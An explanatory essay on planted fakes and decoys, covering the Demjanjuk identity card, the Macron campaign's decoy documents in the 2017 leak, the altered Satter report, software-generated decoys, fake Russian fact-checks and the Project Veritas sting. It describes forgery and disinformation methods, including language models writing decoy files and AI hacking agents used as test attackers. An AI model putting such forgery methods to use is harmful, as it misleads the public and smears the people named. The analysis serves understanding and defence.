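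A few photographs in a bar can account for only a small part of this burden. Films, genuine secrecy and the hazing ritual all encouraged the same belief. An official told the director of national intelligence that the ritual had involved "hundreds and hundreds of people", many of whom never learned that it was fake. Some of the witnesses the Pentagon now has to answer are its own former officers.

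The confession hasn't settled much either. James Fox, a documentary director, called the Journal's article part of a psychological operation, and a reader commenting below it asked whether the whole story was "just a continuation of the disinformation". By admitting that it once planted false evidence about saucers, the military gave the public grounds to doubt both its denials and the confession itself.

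### The Trawniki card

A forger's reputation can cast doubt on a genuine document even when nobody plans it. The longest dispute of this kind concerned John Demjanjuk, a Ukrainian-born car worker in Ohio, and a German identity card. The SS had issued the card at Trawniki, a camp in occupied Poland where it trained guards, many of them Soviet prisoners of war. The card had the number 1393, a photograph, Demjanjuk's name and birth date, and a note of a scar on his back. It also recorded a posting to the Sobibor extermination camp in March 1943. The Red Army had captured the camp's records, so the card came to Western courts from Moscow.

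Demjanjuk said that he had been a prisoner of war, and his lawyers called the card a KGB forgery. This was somewhat plausible, because the KGB did forge documents, as a US government working group was showing in the same years, and Moscow had a motive to discredit Ukrainian émigrés, many of whom were anti-communist. A Soviet forger could quite conceivably have had access to real Trawniki stationery.

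American and Israeli examiners tested the card during the 1980s. They compared the camp officials' signatures with known examples and found nothing in the paper or ink inconsistent with 1942. Julius Grant, a defence expert who had helped expose the forged Hitler diaries, disputed Demjanjuk's own signature. In 1981 a federal judge in Cleveland, Frank Battisti, accepted the card and revoked Demjanjuk's citizenship. A court in Jerusalem also accepted it and in 1988 sentenced him to death as "Ivan the Terrible", a notorious guard at a different camp, Treblinka.

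The Treblinka identification was a mistake, or at least too doubtful to support a death sentence. It rested mainly on survivors' memories, while former guards had named another man, Ivan Marchenko, in statements that emerged from Soviet files. Israel's Supreme Court acquitted Demjanjuk in 1993, although it found that he had been a Trawniki guard and had served at Sobibor. The statements that led to his acquittal came from the government his lawyers had accused of forging evidence against him.

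After the Soviet Union collapsed, investigators could search far more archives. They found a list of guards transferred from Trawniki to Sobibor, and records from the Majdanek and Flossenbürg camps, that matched the card. A forger would have had to plant consistent records in different collections. In 2002 another federal judge, Paul Matia, ruled that the card was authentic, and an appeals court upheld the ruling two years later. At Demjanjuk's last trial, in Munich, a Bavarian police examiner compared the card with other Trawniki cards and judged it genuine. In May 2011 the court convicted him as an accessory to the murder of about 28,000 people at Sobibor. He died in 2012 before his appeal was heard, so the conviction never became final.

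In 2011 the Associated Press reported on a declassified 1985 FBI memo in which agents in Cleveland judged the evidence against Demjanjuk "quite likely fabricated" by the KGB. They based this on Soviet motives rather than a test of his identity card. A judge later ruled that the memo was not grounds for reopening his citizenship case.

The card counts as a side effect because nobody has shown that Moscow forged other documents to discredit it. Moscow wanted the courts to accept the card as genuine.

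### Who was deceived, and who paid

| | Who believed something false | For how long | Cost to the planter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mincemeat | Hitler and most of his high command | About two months before the landing and some weeks after it | No later cost that anyone has shown |
| Area 51 photographs | Local people and UFO believers | Up to 40 years | Public disbelief of later denials, and a share of the cost of an inquiry |
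| Trawniki card | People who accepted the forgery claim | About 30 years | Defence lawyers and some FBI agents doubted genuine Soviet evidence, though the courts accepted it |

How much these deceptions harmed their planters depended largely on whether the planter later needed the same audience to believe something true. Britain never needed the Abwehr's trust, and it would have benefited if the Germans had started to throw away genuine British papers. The US military does need Americans to believe it when it reports that it has no captured spacecraft. The Soviet Union needed Western judges to accept its wartime archives, which gave defence lawyers a reason to bring up its forgeries.

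Much of the burden also fell on people who had forged nothing. In the Demjanjuk case, American, Israeli and German prosecutors repeatedly had to prove that the same identity card was genuine. Survivors and victims' families waited until 2011 for a criminal verdict on his service at Sobibor. A KGB officer considering a forgery in the 1970s would have had no reason to take these harms into account.

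## Decoys and altered documents in leaked archives

Emmanuel Macron's presidential campaign planted false documents in 2017 to confuse hackers. Two days before the vote, somebody published the files the hackers had taken, and the campaign then needed French voters to believe its account of those files.

Macron, a centrist former economy minister, became a front-runner early in 2017. Jeangène Vilmer (2019), in *The “Macron Leaks” Operation*, dates the first phishing emails, which trick people into giving away their passwords, to December 2016. They linked to a copy of Microsoft's sign-in page. One came from an address one letter short of the digital director's and offered advice on resisting cyberattacks. The hackers got into the accounts of at least five of Macron's colleagues, including his speechwriter and the campaign treasurer.

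Mounir Mahjoubi, the digital director, described his counter-measures before anything had leaked. In The Daily Beast's *Fighting Back Against Putin's Hackers* (25 April 2017), he said that staff could flood the fake sign-in pages with true and false passwords, so that the hackers would lose time sorting them. He also said he was sure nobody had broken in, but the latest stolen email is dated 24 April, the day before the article appeared.

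After the vote he described a larger operation to the New York Times, in an article that The Independent also published as *French election*. The campaign had created dozens of false email accounts and filled them with false documents, so that the hackers would have to work out which accounts were real. "I don't think we prevented them," he said. "We just slowed them down."

### The dump

On 3 May, two hours before the last televised debate, an anonymous user of the message board 4chan posted two documents suggesting that Macron had a company on Nevis and a bank account in the Cayman Islands. His opponent, the far-right candidate Marine Le Pen, hinted during the debate that he had an account in the Bahamas. Journalists and researchers quickly showed that the documents were forgeries. On the morning of 5 May the same user promised more, and at 8:35 that evening links to the stolen archive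 appeared on 4chan. It contained 15 gigabytes, including 21,075 emails. WikiLeaks shared the link within the hour.

French law bars candidates from campaigning between midnight on the Friday and the close of polls on the Sunday. At 11:56 p.m. that Friday, the campaign confirmed the hack in a statement and said that the people circulating the files had added many fakes to the authentic ones "in order to sow doubt and disinformation". It didn't mention any fakes of its own.

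Mahjoubi later listed four kinds of material in the archive:

| Material | Who made it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Genuine campaign files | Macron's staff | A reprimand for not invoicing a cup of coffee |
| Files unrelated to the campaign | Various companies | Papers from 2002 about a maker of SIM cards, in a folder named "Macron_201705" |
| Forgeries | The hackers or leakers | Messages hinting that Macron used cocaine |
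| Decoys | The campaign | An email about a plot to scrap Airbus aircraft |

The examples in the last two rows are partly guesswork, because Mahjoubi wouldn't say which fakes were his. Jeangène Vilmer attributes the Airbus email to the campaign because of its jokes. The email, purportedly from the campaign's director of general affairs, describes a plan to scrap the A400M, a military transport aircraft, after the election and buy from Boeing instead. It is copied to "Bill Trumendous" at the CIA, a character in a French spy comedy. The recipients, "David Teubey" and "Greg Latache", were invented by two French comedians, and their surnames are slang for a stupid person and a useless one. A foreign hacker probably wouldn't have known these references, but any French prankster could have written the email.

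Antton Rouget, a journalist who spent a year investigating the archive, estimated that about 80% of it was genuine. His figure, which Jeangène Vilmer quotes, doesn't separate the leakers' fakes from the campaign's. It also doesn't mean that a damaging document had an 80% chance of being real, since forgers have more reason to write scandalous emails than dull ones. Suppose that an archive holds 800 genuine documents and 200 fakes, and that 1% of the genuine ones and 25% of the fakes look scandalous. Then 8 genuine documents and 50 fakes look scandalous, so a scandalous-looking document has only about a 14% chance of being genuine.

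One of Macron's colleagues later said that the fakes had let the campaign pass off real emails as false. The example was an authentic message in which a manager wrote that the campaign would have to lay off as many employees as possible after 5 May. The remark is valuable evidence because politicians who benefit from the liar's dividend rarely admit it. However, it is unclear from the remark whether the fakes that helped were the leakers' or the campaign's own, or how many people believed the denial.

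### How much the decoys mattered

In *The Macron Leaks*, a commentary for the Washington think tank CSIS, Boris Toucas gives the campaign's tactics most of the credit. In his account, the campaign delivered "the kiss of death" when it announced that the archive contained fakes, Mahjoubi boasted of having planted some, and WikiLeaks had to distance itself from the affair. Reporters then lost interest in the documents and wrote about the attack.

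The order of events doesn't fit this account well. (Toucas also dates the dump to 21 April, two weeks too early.) The campaign's statement of 5 May blamed the fakes only on the people circulating the files. According to Hulcoop and colleagues, staff told the press about the campaign's own decoys after the vote. Some reporters may have heard the day before the vote, judging by an American headline of 6 May, but the media blackout had already begun. Few voters can therefore have dismissed the archive because of the decoys. They had more reason to dismiss it because of the leakers' forgeries, which the campaign had denounced just before the blackout.

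WikiLeaks had other reasons for caution. The files had come through 4chan, and WikiLeaks tweeted that they might be a practical joke, as ECFR's *The Macron leak that wasn’t* recounts. At the end of July it published a searchable archive of 21,075 emails that it described as verified.

The decoys may have helped earlier by wasting the hackers' time. The hackers had up to eleven days to go through the last of the emails, yet they published everything unsorted, a few hours before the deadline. John Hultquist of the security firm FireEye thought they had been in a hurry. But Jeangène Vilmer argues that they timed the release so that the campaign couldn't answer and French broadcasters couldn't examine the files. Mahjoubi told the New York Times that he would be happy if the decoys had wasted a minute of the hackers' time, but nobody outside the operation knows how much they wasted.

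Mounir Mahjoubi, the Macron campaign's digital director, is the main witness to its use of decoys, but his statements are inconsistent. In April he spoke of false passwords, and in May of false accounts full of documents. He refused to tell the New York Times whether the leaked archive included the campaign's own false documents, then listed the campaign's false emails among the archive's contents. Schultz (2017), in *#MacronLeaks falls flat*, a report for the German broadcaster DW, writes that the decoys had a different purpose, to embarrass anyone who went looking for scandal. The Outline doubted that the password trick was feasible, since the hackers had still taken five entire mailboxes.

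The American national security blog emptywheel was more sceptical. Its post *Macron's False Documents* asks how a digital team of 18, many of them busy making videos, could have forged documents in bulk. It suggests that France's foreign intelligence service may have done the work, possibly with help from the US National Security Agency. This is speculation based on the team's size and on reports that intelligence services had been in touch with the campaign. The post also treats Mahjoubi's April denial of a break-in as deliberate but understandable disinformation. If he was willing to mislead the hackers through the press in April, his May account may also have been meant to mislead them.

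The planting is documented in the sense that the campaign admitted it. Its scale rests on the campaign's word.

Admitting to fakes also made the public case against Russia easier to question, because much of it came from traces in the files. Lawfare's *The Macron Leaks* (2017) describes nine spreadsheets that a user with a Russian name had edited on 27 March in a Russian version of Excel. emptywheel's *The Macron Hack* had already warned against assuming that hackers leave such traces by accident. Once the campaign said it had put false material in the archive, a sceptic could ask whether it had planted the traces too, though there is no evidence that it did.

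Several other things would have limited the damage even without decoys. The contents were dull, partly because staff had assumed that somebody might steal their email and kept sensitive matters for encrypted apps and conversations in person. The electoral commission asked the media not to report the contents, and most complied. American far-right accounts launched the leak in English under the hashtag #MacronLeaks, which was unlikely to appeal to French nationalists. Media Manipulation Casebook's *#MacronLeaks* calls the leak's overall impact "debatable" and notes the argument that the blackout kept it from spreading. Macron won 66.1% of the vote, and even a much more damaging leak would have struggled to change the result in two days.

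The decoys probably made a small difference, then, and the leakers' own forgeries a larger one. The leakers had made the campaign's statement true.

### The altered report from David Satter's mailbox

Whoever altered the journalist David Satter's stolen report in 2016 was more careful. On 7 October Satter clicked a link in a fake Google security warning and typed his password into a copy of Google's sign-in page. He had temporarily turned off two-factor authentication, which would have protected him. Fifteen days later the pro-Russian group CyberBerkut published several of his documents. Hulcoop and colleagues found signs of alteration in only one.

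It was a report to the National Endowment for Democracy, an American foundation, about a Russian investigative series at Radio Liberty, a broadcaster that the US government funds. The forger made these changes:

- Satter had listed 14 articles, and the published version listed 24. Nearly all the additions were real articles from other outlets, mostly about the wealth of people close to Vladimir Putin. Alexei Navalny, the anti-corruption campaigner, had written four of them.
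- The forger removed or reworded references to Radio Liberty, which turned one broadcaster's series into a secret programme paying journalists across the Russian press.
- Dates and totals changed to make room for the extra articles.
- A remark about a translator disappeared, along with a clause about the risks of writing without a full-time job.

Most of what a suspicious reader could look up was therefore true. The articles existed and Satter had written the report, but the connection between them was false. The Russian state news agency RIA Novosti gave airtime to people who said the document revealed a CIA plan for a "colour revolution", a popular uprising like those in several former Soviet states.

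The altered version also mentioned an article due to appear in the newspaper Vedomosti on 24 or 25 October, after CyberBerkut's post. This could mean the forger had access to surveillance of the reporter. But Hulcoop and colleagues couldn't find any such article, so the forger may have invented it or guessed wrong.

Without Satter's original for comparison, anyone checking the report for changes would have had little evidence, because CyberBerkut posted it as screenshots, which carry none of the file's metadata. Signature checks, which can authenticate some leaked emails, don't work on screenshots. In a similar case involving the Open Society Foundations, a grant-making network, the forger left small mistakes, such as a sum of money in a column meant for dates and "an" in front of a plural. Readers could easily have taken these for an office worker's typing errors.

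The main victims of the alteration were Navalny and the other journalists on the list, none of whom had lost any documents in this theft. To clear himself, Navalny would have needed Satter's private file. The owner of such a file may not want to publish it or may have no legal right to, and the person smeared by the altered version may not know which parts are false beyond the lines about themselves. Anyone who corrects a stolen document also confirms that the rest of it is genuine. Lawfare had warned before the French leak that an official who says every email is real except the paragraph that makes him look bad would not persuade many people.

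By the time reporters have traced an alteration, readers may already believe the story. Hulcoop and colleagues cite research suggesting that directly refuting a rumour can help it spread.

The forger's first aim was to smear, which required readers to trust the archive. This may explain why one altered report appeared among documents that seem untouched. Hulcoop and colleagues think such leaks can also leave people too tired to work out what is true. Exposing the forgeries helped the victim in the Macron case because his campaign, unlike Satter, wanted the public to distrust the archive.

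### Decoys that software writes

Writing decoys by hand is slow, and researchers have spent more than a decade trying to automate it. A report from 2011, *DARPA-funded fake docs track unauthorized users*, describes an early system from Columbia University, which the Pentagon's research agency paid for. It generated false PDF and Word files that alerted their owner when somebody opened them. (emptywheel thought that a sensible campaign would have put such beacons in its decoys.)

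Later projects tried to make fakes that could survive a close reading. Random text won't fool a thief who knows roughly what a document should say and can search for the expected words. *Reversing the asymmetry in data exfiltration* (2018) builds each fake from the real document, and some experimentation suggested that the two should share about 70% of their words. The paper makes changes throughout the text, on the grounds that the sensitive content is seldom confined to a few words. In a bid for a contract, for example, the price means little without the terms around it.

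WE-FORGE, a system from Dartmouth College, makes false versions of patents. The name stands for Word Embedding–based Fake Online Repository Generation Engine, according to Scientific American. A word embedding represents each word as a list of numbers, with similar lists for words used in similar contexts, so software can find a plausible substitute by looking for a word with similar numbers. A single patent can contain more than 1,000 concepts with up to 20 possible replacements each, SciTechDaily reports. Changing two of 1,000 concepts would allow about 200 million versions. V. S. Subrahmanian, who led the work, says in Route Fifty's *Protecting government secrets with an AI-powered canary trap* (2021) that even a thief who picks the right version may not be confident that it is the right one. Whoever wrote the original can also guide the choice of changes.

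A thief who has one real formula and 99 equally plausible fakes, and tests them one at a time, will need about 50 tests on average to find the real one. At half a day per test, that takes about 25 days. If a quick check eliminates nine in ten of the fakes, only about 10 remain, and the average falls to less than three days.

Language models have made the fakes more fluent. *Controllable Fake Document Infilling for Cyber Deception* (2022) blanks out parts of a technical document and has a model refill them. In its experiments, the system consistently did better than the alternatives at making the original hard for readers to identify and at protecting the critical information. According to the paper, human judges are still the best test.

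A decoy also has to look right in its surroundings. *Contextual Chart Generation for Cyber Deception* (2024) points out that an intruder will be suspicious of a chart that doesn't match the text around it, and that charts from image generators looked artificial at the time. *Deception for Cyber Defence* (2022) describes simulating people's interactions with documents as well as the text, since a folder that nobody ever opens or edits looks odd.

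The newest work makes the whole computer a decoy. *LLMHoney* (2025) uses a language model to answer an intruder's commands, and proposes having the model write a false file whenever the intruder tries to open one that doesn't exist. Its evaluation used 138 commands, mostly one at a time, and no real attackers. *Honeyval* (2026) tests decoy web services based on 16 practical applications, with AI hacking agents as the attackers, and found that the models showed "clear promise". Both projects test whether a decoy system convinces an intruder, but a campaign facing a leak would also need to know what the public will make of the files.

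Decoys of this kind protect a document's details much better than its gist. A thief who steals 100 versions of a drug formula can't use any of them without finding the right one, but the same thief could publish all 100 versions of an embarrassing memo, and readers would notice what they have in common. If every version describes a bribe and only the amount varies, the decoys hide only the amount. They could hide the bribe only if some versions left it out.

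### Whom a decoy deceives

Planting decoys in one's own files seems easy to defend. The hackers had no right to the documents, so the campaign had little obligation to give them accurate ones, and Mahjoubi's newspaper interviewers compared the decoys to the fake notes a bank teller keeps for a robbery. The archive also included people's private notes and restaurant bookings, which were of no public interest. Toucas draws the general lesson that the way to deter thieves is to make sure confidential information becomes "obsolete or dubious if published".

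But decoys can deceive an employee who copies files to expose a fraud as well as a foreign spy. The 2011 report noted this about the Pentagon's project, which it said would keep leaks from undesirables, "be they enemy forces or concerned citizens". If a company scatters false memos through its network and a genuine memo about a dangerous product then reaches a newspaper, the company can call it a decoy and produce other decoys to support the claim. Only the company knows which memos it made up. Without planted decoys, it would have to claim that some unknown person forged the memo, which is harder to believe.

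This mattered in France even without a whistleblower, because the campaign's employees had an obvious interest in knowing that a manager planned to lay off as many of them as possible. One can defend planting the decoys and still condemn the denial of that email. But planting plausible fakes makes such a denial easier, and an organisation will be tempted to use it when a leak comes out a few hours before a deadline.

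Decoys can also hurt the people they name. The Macron archive included an obviously fake, obscene email in the name of the campaign's director of general affairs, insulting "the people". By the Saturday morning, a Twitter user was presenting it as his real words. The campaign may have written the email itself, in which case it smeared its own official.

Plausible decoys are harder to spot than absurd ones, so they waste more of a hacker's time but are also more likely to mislead citizens. The owner could reduce this harm by depositing a sealed list of the decoys with a court or an election authority in advance, to be published once the danger has passed. The owner could then disown only the files on the list. In the days after the French election, Mahjoubi refused even to say what kind of documents his team had invented.

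## Fakes made to be exposed

Macron's campaign planted fakes among its own files, but a fake made to be exposed has to look like an opponent's work. In the first weeks of Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, pro-Russian accounts passed off fakes as Ukrainian with little more than captions.

### The fake fact-checks of March 2022

On 3 March 2022 Daniil Bezsonov, an official of the Russian-backed separatist region of Donetsk, tweeted a video that he said revealed how Ukrainians make fakes. It showed two clips of a huge explosion. According to the captions, Ukrainian propagandists had passed off the first as a Russian missile strike on Kharkiv, and the second was the original footage of a 2017 explosion at an arms depot. The depot explosion was real, but there was almost no sign that any Ukrainian had posted the first version.

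Researchers at Clemson University, working with ProPublica, collected more than a dozen videos like this, which had drawn over a million views on pro-Russian Telegram channels. On 1 March the state-controlled network Channel One showed a still from one of them on its morning news to warn "inexperienced viewers" about fake pictures of destroyed Russian vehicles. Three days later the Russian embassy in Geneva tweeted a video that began with another example, in which somebody had supposedly pasted the letter Z, the mark on Russia's invading vehicles, onto a wreck.

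Patrick Warren, who co-leads Clemson's Media Forensics Hub, grew suspicious because he had been following war footage on Telegram closely and had never seen the fakes. Searches found no copies of them, and none of the videos cited a post in which a Ukrainian had shared one. The metadata of two videos suggested that their makers had used one clip as both the fake and the original, which would explain why no copies turned up. A video file can store the names of the clips an editor combined to make it. A genuine comparison would list two files, the fake and the original, but each of these videos listed the same file twice. The researchers got the same result when they made a test video from two copies of one clip.

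In those two cases, whoever made the debunking also made the "Ukrainian" version, by putting a false caption on a second copy of the original. That doesn't quite prove that no Ukrainian had made the false claim, because an honest fact-checker might have seen a real post and recreated it instead of downloading it. The failed searches make this unlikely, though they could have missed a deleted post or a private chat. For most of the other videos, the searches are the main evidence.

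Nobody has identified the makers, and ProPublica couldn't tell whether there was one or many. The planting is documented for two videos and probable for the rest. The Russian state's part in making them is only alleged, since Channel One and the embassy used the videos but that doesn't show that the state ordered them.

In South Carolina Public Radio's *How Clemson's Media Forensics Hub is spotting faked fact-checks*, Warren describes a clip of a Ukrainian armoured vehicle to which somebody had added a Z and crude computer-generated flames. Viewers were supposed to see through it and blame the Ukrainian media. Accounts also used an easier method, finding a post that hardly anyone had read and "fact-checking" it for a large audience. Metadata can't expose that method, since the post exists. Warren also said that if a British or American outlet reported on the phony fact-checks, Russian media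 could tell their viewers that even the BBC was discussing Ukrainian lies.

He thought the aim was to make Russian speakers doubt genuine footage of wrecked Russian vehicles and bombed buildings. The videos first appeared a few days after the invasion, before most of that footage existed. They didn't need a huge online audience, because, as Joan Donovan of Harvard's Shorenstein Center told ProPublica, state television could present them as examples of what was happening online.

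### From Telegram channels to a "fact-checking network"

The Telegram channel War on Fakes opened on 23 February 2022, the day before Russia invaded Ukraine. By May it had more than 700,000 subscribers and websites in six languages, according to DFRLab's *How Russia employs fake fact-checking in its disinformation arsenal*. (DFRLab is a research group at the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank.) Russia's defence ministry had shared the channel's posts dozens of times. A separate project, run by a political movement that Vladimir Putin heads, offered prizes such as music subscriptions for the best "patriotic content" about Western fakes.

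DFRLab found that channels of this kind mixed accurate or partly accurate fact-checks with false debunkings of real news and debunkings of supposed Ukrainian fakes that never circulated. The accurate fact-checks probably make the others more believable. Only the invented Ukrainian fakes are fully preemptive fabrication, since a false debunking of real news comes after the evidence.

The treatment of Bucha shows how close the two can be. After Russian troops left this suburb of Kyiv in the spring of 2022, hundreds of bodies were found. A Telegram channel called Antifake Osnova posted a video of a mannequin as proof that Ukrainians had staged a corpse there. A Russian actor had originally posted the video while preparing for a film. As with the Kharkiv explosion, somebody had taken unrelated footage and attributed it to Ukraine. But this time the claim was a response to existing photographs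 of the bodies. It may have persuaded people more easily because they had been hearing about Ukrainian fakes for a month.

Later debunkings were more elaborate. In January 2023 a missile destroyed an apartment building in Dnipro and killed at least 46 people. Ukrainian officials and outside experts identified it as a Russian Kh-22 cruise missile. *Fake 'Fact-Checks' Seek to Obscure Russian Role in War* (The Moscow Times, 2023) describes how War on Fakes blamed Ukrainian air defence and published a dashcam video and a diagram full of trigonometry. The site publishes so many claims that they often contradict one another. Jakub Kalensky, an analyst at a European centre that studies hybrid threats, thinks this is deliberate and meant to convince readers that the truth is impossible to find.

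Some Russians now call evidence fake without knowing much about the events. In 2022 a pensioner in his early seventies, talking to researchers about everyday life, suddenly brought up "Busha or Bucha or wherever it might be". He said that he could spot fakes easily and that the arrangement of the bodies showed this was one. He was repeating what pro-government channels had said. Other Russians avoid taking a position by saying that everything is complicated and nobody knows the whole truth.

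An online experiment with 2,949 Russians in autumn 2023 tested both reactions. Participants read a Telegram-style story about a Russian missile attack or about inflation, and some also read a debunking of it. Debunkings by either political side made the stories less credible, and the pro-government debunking of the missile story had about twice the effect of any other. General trust in the media didn't change. Debunkings also increased agreement among Putin's critics, but not his supporters, that the war was too complicated to blame anyone. Each person saw only one debunking, once, so the experiment can't show the effect of seeing them for years.

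The people behind War on Fakes were unknown in 2022, but in 2023 the European Union sanctioned ANO Dialog, a Russian non-profit close to the Kremlin, for running the site, as DW reports. ANO Dialog and the state news agency TASS then founded the international Global Fact-Checking Network. They presented it at a Moscow-backed forum in November 2024, according to the European Digital Media Observatory (EDMO), and the foreign ministry announced its launch in April 2025. Euronews (2025) thought it no coincidence that the name closely resembles that of the International Fact-Checking Network, an established association.

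The network claims more than 95 experts from 47 countries, according to TASS's *Global Fact-Checking Network publishes over 100 free training resources*. Maiquel Rosauro examined its membership for the Brazilian fact-checking agency Lupa and found that it included Tim Anderson, an Australia-based writer who has called the Bucha massacre a fraud. One member organisation is itself an ANO Dialog project.

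Its articles also still use the old method. Rosauro describes a check of a tabloid story about an explosion and a president's supposed worries about his own security. The tabloid hadn't said that the explosion was an attack, but the check was written to refute that claim anyway. Readers can look up the original story, which they couldn't do with the videos of 2022.

### The false accuser at The Washington Post

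Blaming a fake on an opponent is risky because people may ask where the opponent published it, so it's safer to get the opponent to publish it. On 9 November 2017 The Washington Post reported an allegation that Roy Moore, the Republican candidate for a US Senate seat in Alabama, had initiated a sexual encounter with a 14-year-old girl when he was in his early thirties. Moore denied doing anything improper. The next morning Beth Reinhard, who had worked on the story, received an email from someone calling herself "Lindsay James", who hinted that she also knew something about Moore.

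The Post reported the rest itself, in an article that The Philadelphia Inquirer reprinted as *Woman approached Washington Post with false tale about Roy Moore* (2017). The woman gave her real name, Jaime Phillips, once Reinhard insisted on knowing more about her. At a restaurant in Virginia, she said that Moore had made her pregnant in 1992, when she was 15, and had driven her to Mississippi for an abortion. She kept asking Reinhard to guarantee that her story would make Moore lose the election. Reinhard said she couldn't predict the story's effect, explained that the Post would have to check it, and asked for documents.

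The newspaper then worked through the details:

1. Phillips said she had lived in Alabama for only one summer as a teenager, but her mobile number had an Alabama area code.
2. Reinhard called the mortgage company in New York State where Phillips said she worked. Nobody of that name worked there.
3. Alice Crites, a researcher at the Post, found a fundraising page from May on which a Jaime Phillips said she was moving to New York to work in the "conservative media movement" and combat the lies of the liberal press. The name is fairly common, but one of the two donors had the same name as Phillips's daughter.
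4. Another reporter, Stephanie McCrummen, met Phillips with Post videographers at the next table, asked for photo identification and showed her the page. Phillips said that the job had been with the Daily Caller, a conservative website, and had fallen through. She named a "Kathy Johnson" as her interviewer, but the site's executive editor said that no such person worked there.
5. On 27 November reporters watched Phillips walk into the offices of Project Veritas, a group that uses false identities and hidden cameras to expose what it sees as media bias.

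The first two checks, along with the lack of documents to support her account, would probably have kept the story out of the paper. Identifying who was behind it also took luck, because Phillips had left a public page under her own name. A more careful impostor would have failed to get published but might have escaped exposure. The same checks could also turn away honest people. A frightened victim might distrust the phone and want to meet the reporter alone, as Phillips did, and few people keep papers to prove what happened to them at 15.

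The Post's reporters documented the planting by recording Phillips's account and following her to the office. Its purpose has to be inferred, because James O'Keefe, the founder of Project Veritas, declined to answer questions. Martin Baron, the Post's executive editor, concluded that the group intended to publicise the conversation if his reporters fell for the trap. If they had published the story, its exposure would have damaged their reputation for checking, on which the genuine accusations also depended. Even without a published story, a hidden recording of an unguarded remark about wanting Moore to lose could have been useful. The false story came a day too late to preempt the first accusation, but it was still weeks before the vote and could have cast doubt on any later accusation.

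The plan seems to have extended beyond Moore. Starting in July, months before the Post's article, Phillips joined two dozen networking groups for journalists and left-leaning people, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Endeavor to infiltrate Washington Post dates back months* (2017).

Others tried simpler fakes at the same time. A Twitter user claimed that a Post reporter named Beth had offered a woman $1,000 to accuse Moore, and the conservative website Gateway Pundit spread the claim. On 14 November an Alabama pastor reported a voicemail from a man who said he was from the Post and was looking for women to make damaging remarks about Moore for money. The Post doesn't pay for information, and nobody there had made the call. The caller was impersonating the Post to discredit it, but no evidence links him to Project Veritas.

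### The Killian memos

Thirteen years earlier, CBS News had failed the kind of test that the Post passed. On 8 September 2004, eight weeks before a presidential election, it broadcast memos supposedly written in the early 1970s by the late Jerry Killian, George W. Bush's commander in the Texas Air National Guard. According to the memos, Bush had disobeyed an order to take a medical examination, and Killian was under pressure to improve Bush's evaluation.

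Within hours, conservative bloggers objected that the lettering looked like it came from Microsoft Word, not a typewriter of the period. CBS had only copies, so nobody could test the ink or paper. Its source, Bill Burkett, a retired Guard officer and a critic of Bush, admitted that he had misled the network about where he got them. He then said that they came from a woman called Lucy Ramirez, whom nobody has found. Twelve days after the broadcast, CBS said that it could not vouch for the memos. A panel it appointed condemned the reporting, and the producer lost her job, but the panel did not formally decide whether the memos were forged.

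Some Democrats suggested that Republicans had planted the memos so that their exposure as fakes would protect Bush. Terry McAuliffe, the party's chairman, raised the name of Roger Stone, a Republican operative, who denied involvement. Maurice Hinchey, a congressman from New York, said he believed the memos came from Bush's strategist, Karl Rove. Neither McAuliffe nor Hinchey produced proof.

The main argument that the memos were planted is that Bush gained from their exposure, but he would also have gained if a clumsy opponent had forged them. Forging the memos simply to hurt Bush would have required only a word processor. Planting them to be exposed would also have required Burkett to pass them on, CBS to broadcast them without solid authentication, and somebody to notice the lettering before the vote.

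According to Bush's genuine Guard records, he lost his flying status in 1972 because he missed a medical examination. Killian's former secretary said she had not typed the memos and thought they were fake, but that they reflected what Killian believed at the time. Neither point got much attention once the argument moved to typefaces. After September, reporters who returned to the subject of Bush's service had to deal with the forgery first.

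### Reported dead, then shown alive

CBS could have spent longer checking its memos. Reports of abuse in custody are harder to check because the police or the army control the prisoner, the hospital and often the body.

After Iran's disputed presidential election in 2009, security forces killed protesters, and former detainees said that guards had raped them. Mehdi Karroubi, a defeated candidate, gathered the testimony. One case he raised was that of Saeedeh Pouraghaei. In the version that circulated among the opposition, translated in NIAC's *Saeedeh Pouraghaei*, plain-clothes agents arrested her for chanting "Allahu Akbar" from her roof, and about 20 days later her mother identified a partly burned body. Mir Hossein Mousavi, the leading opposition candidate, attended a ceremony for her.

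A judicial panel rejected all the rape allegations in September and called for the arrest of people spreading false ones, according to JURIST's *Iran judicial panel rejects rape charges made by detained protestors* (2009). The panel used the Pouraghaei case against Karroubi, saying that she was a habitual runaway and was missing, and that he had accepted that the story was false. According to the Los Angeles Times' *IRAN* (2009), Karroubi replied that the panel had attributed lies to him. He also had evidence about other people that was unrelated to her case, including a young man's medical records.

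The claim that she then appeared on television is poorly sourced. It comes from a personal blog, Kimber's Iran Log (2009), which quotes a tweet of 25 September. The blog also repeats another site's remark that the claims of her death were "now discounted" and that some people believed the regime had manufactured the story to discredit the opposition. The remark doesn't name these people or give their evidence.

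She was probably alive, since even opposition sympathisers accepted that she was. Oddly, the panel's report, as the blog translates it, quotes her mother describing a memorial service the family held, though the mother supposedly didn't know whether her daughter had run away or been arrested. Somebody may have told the family that she was dead, but it is equally possible that the panel's quotations are unreliable. Planting is alleged, but the sourcing is too thin to count the case as an example of the tactic.

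Iranian state television would be unreliable even with better sourcing. According to Amnesty International's *Iran* (2009), it showed a woman who claimed to be Neda Agha Soltan and said "I'm alive". A bystander had used a phone to film Agha Soltan dying of a gunshot wound, and the doctor who tried to save her described her death to Amnesty. State television also announced that another reported victim, Taraneh Mousavi, was living in Canada. A cleric related to the woman in Canada had privately given Karroubi information showing that the announcement was false. The original story about Mousavi is itself disputed, and two Iranian journalists were still defending their reporting of it a year later, according to Radio Zamaneh (2010).

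The Syrian case has better sources. On 23 September 2011, Amnesty International's *New evidence of Syria brutality emerges as woman’s mutilated body is found* (2011) reported that the family of Zainab al-Hosni, an 18-year-old from Homs, had found her body without its head and arms. Her brother, an activist, had apparently died under torture. She became a symbol of the uprising against Bashar al-Assad, and protesters called her the "flower of Syria", according to the Associated Press (2011).

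On 4 October state television interviewed a woman who gave her name as Zainab al-Hosni and said she had run away from brothers who mistreated her. This time the family confirmed that it was her, although they hadn't been able to speak to her, according to a joint statement by Amnesty and Human Rights Watch (2011). The broadcaster repeated the interview over the next two days. A government-controlled rights group demanded that Amnesty and Human Rights Watch apologise for lies that it said had provoked violence, according to AsiaNews' *After Amnesty reported her decapitated, Zainab al-Hosni appears on TV*.

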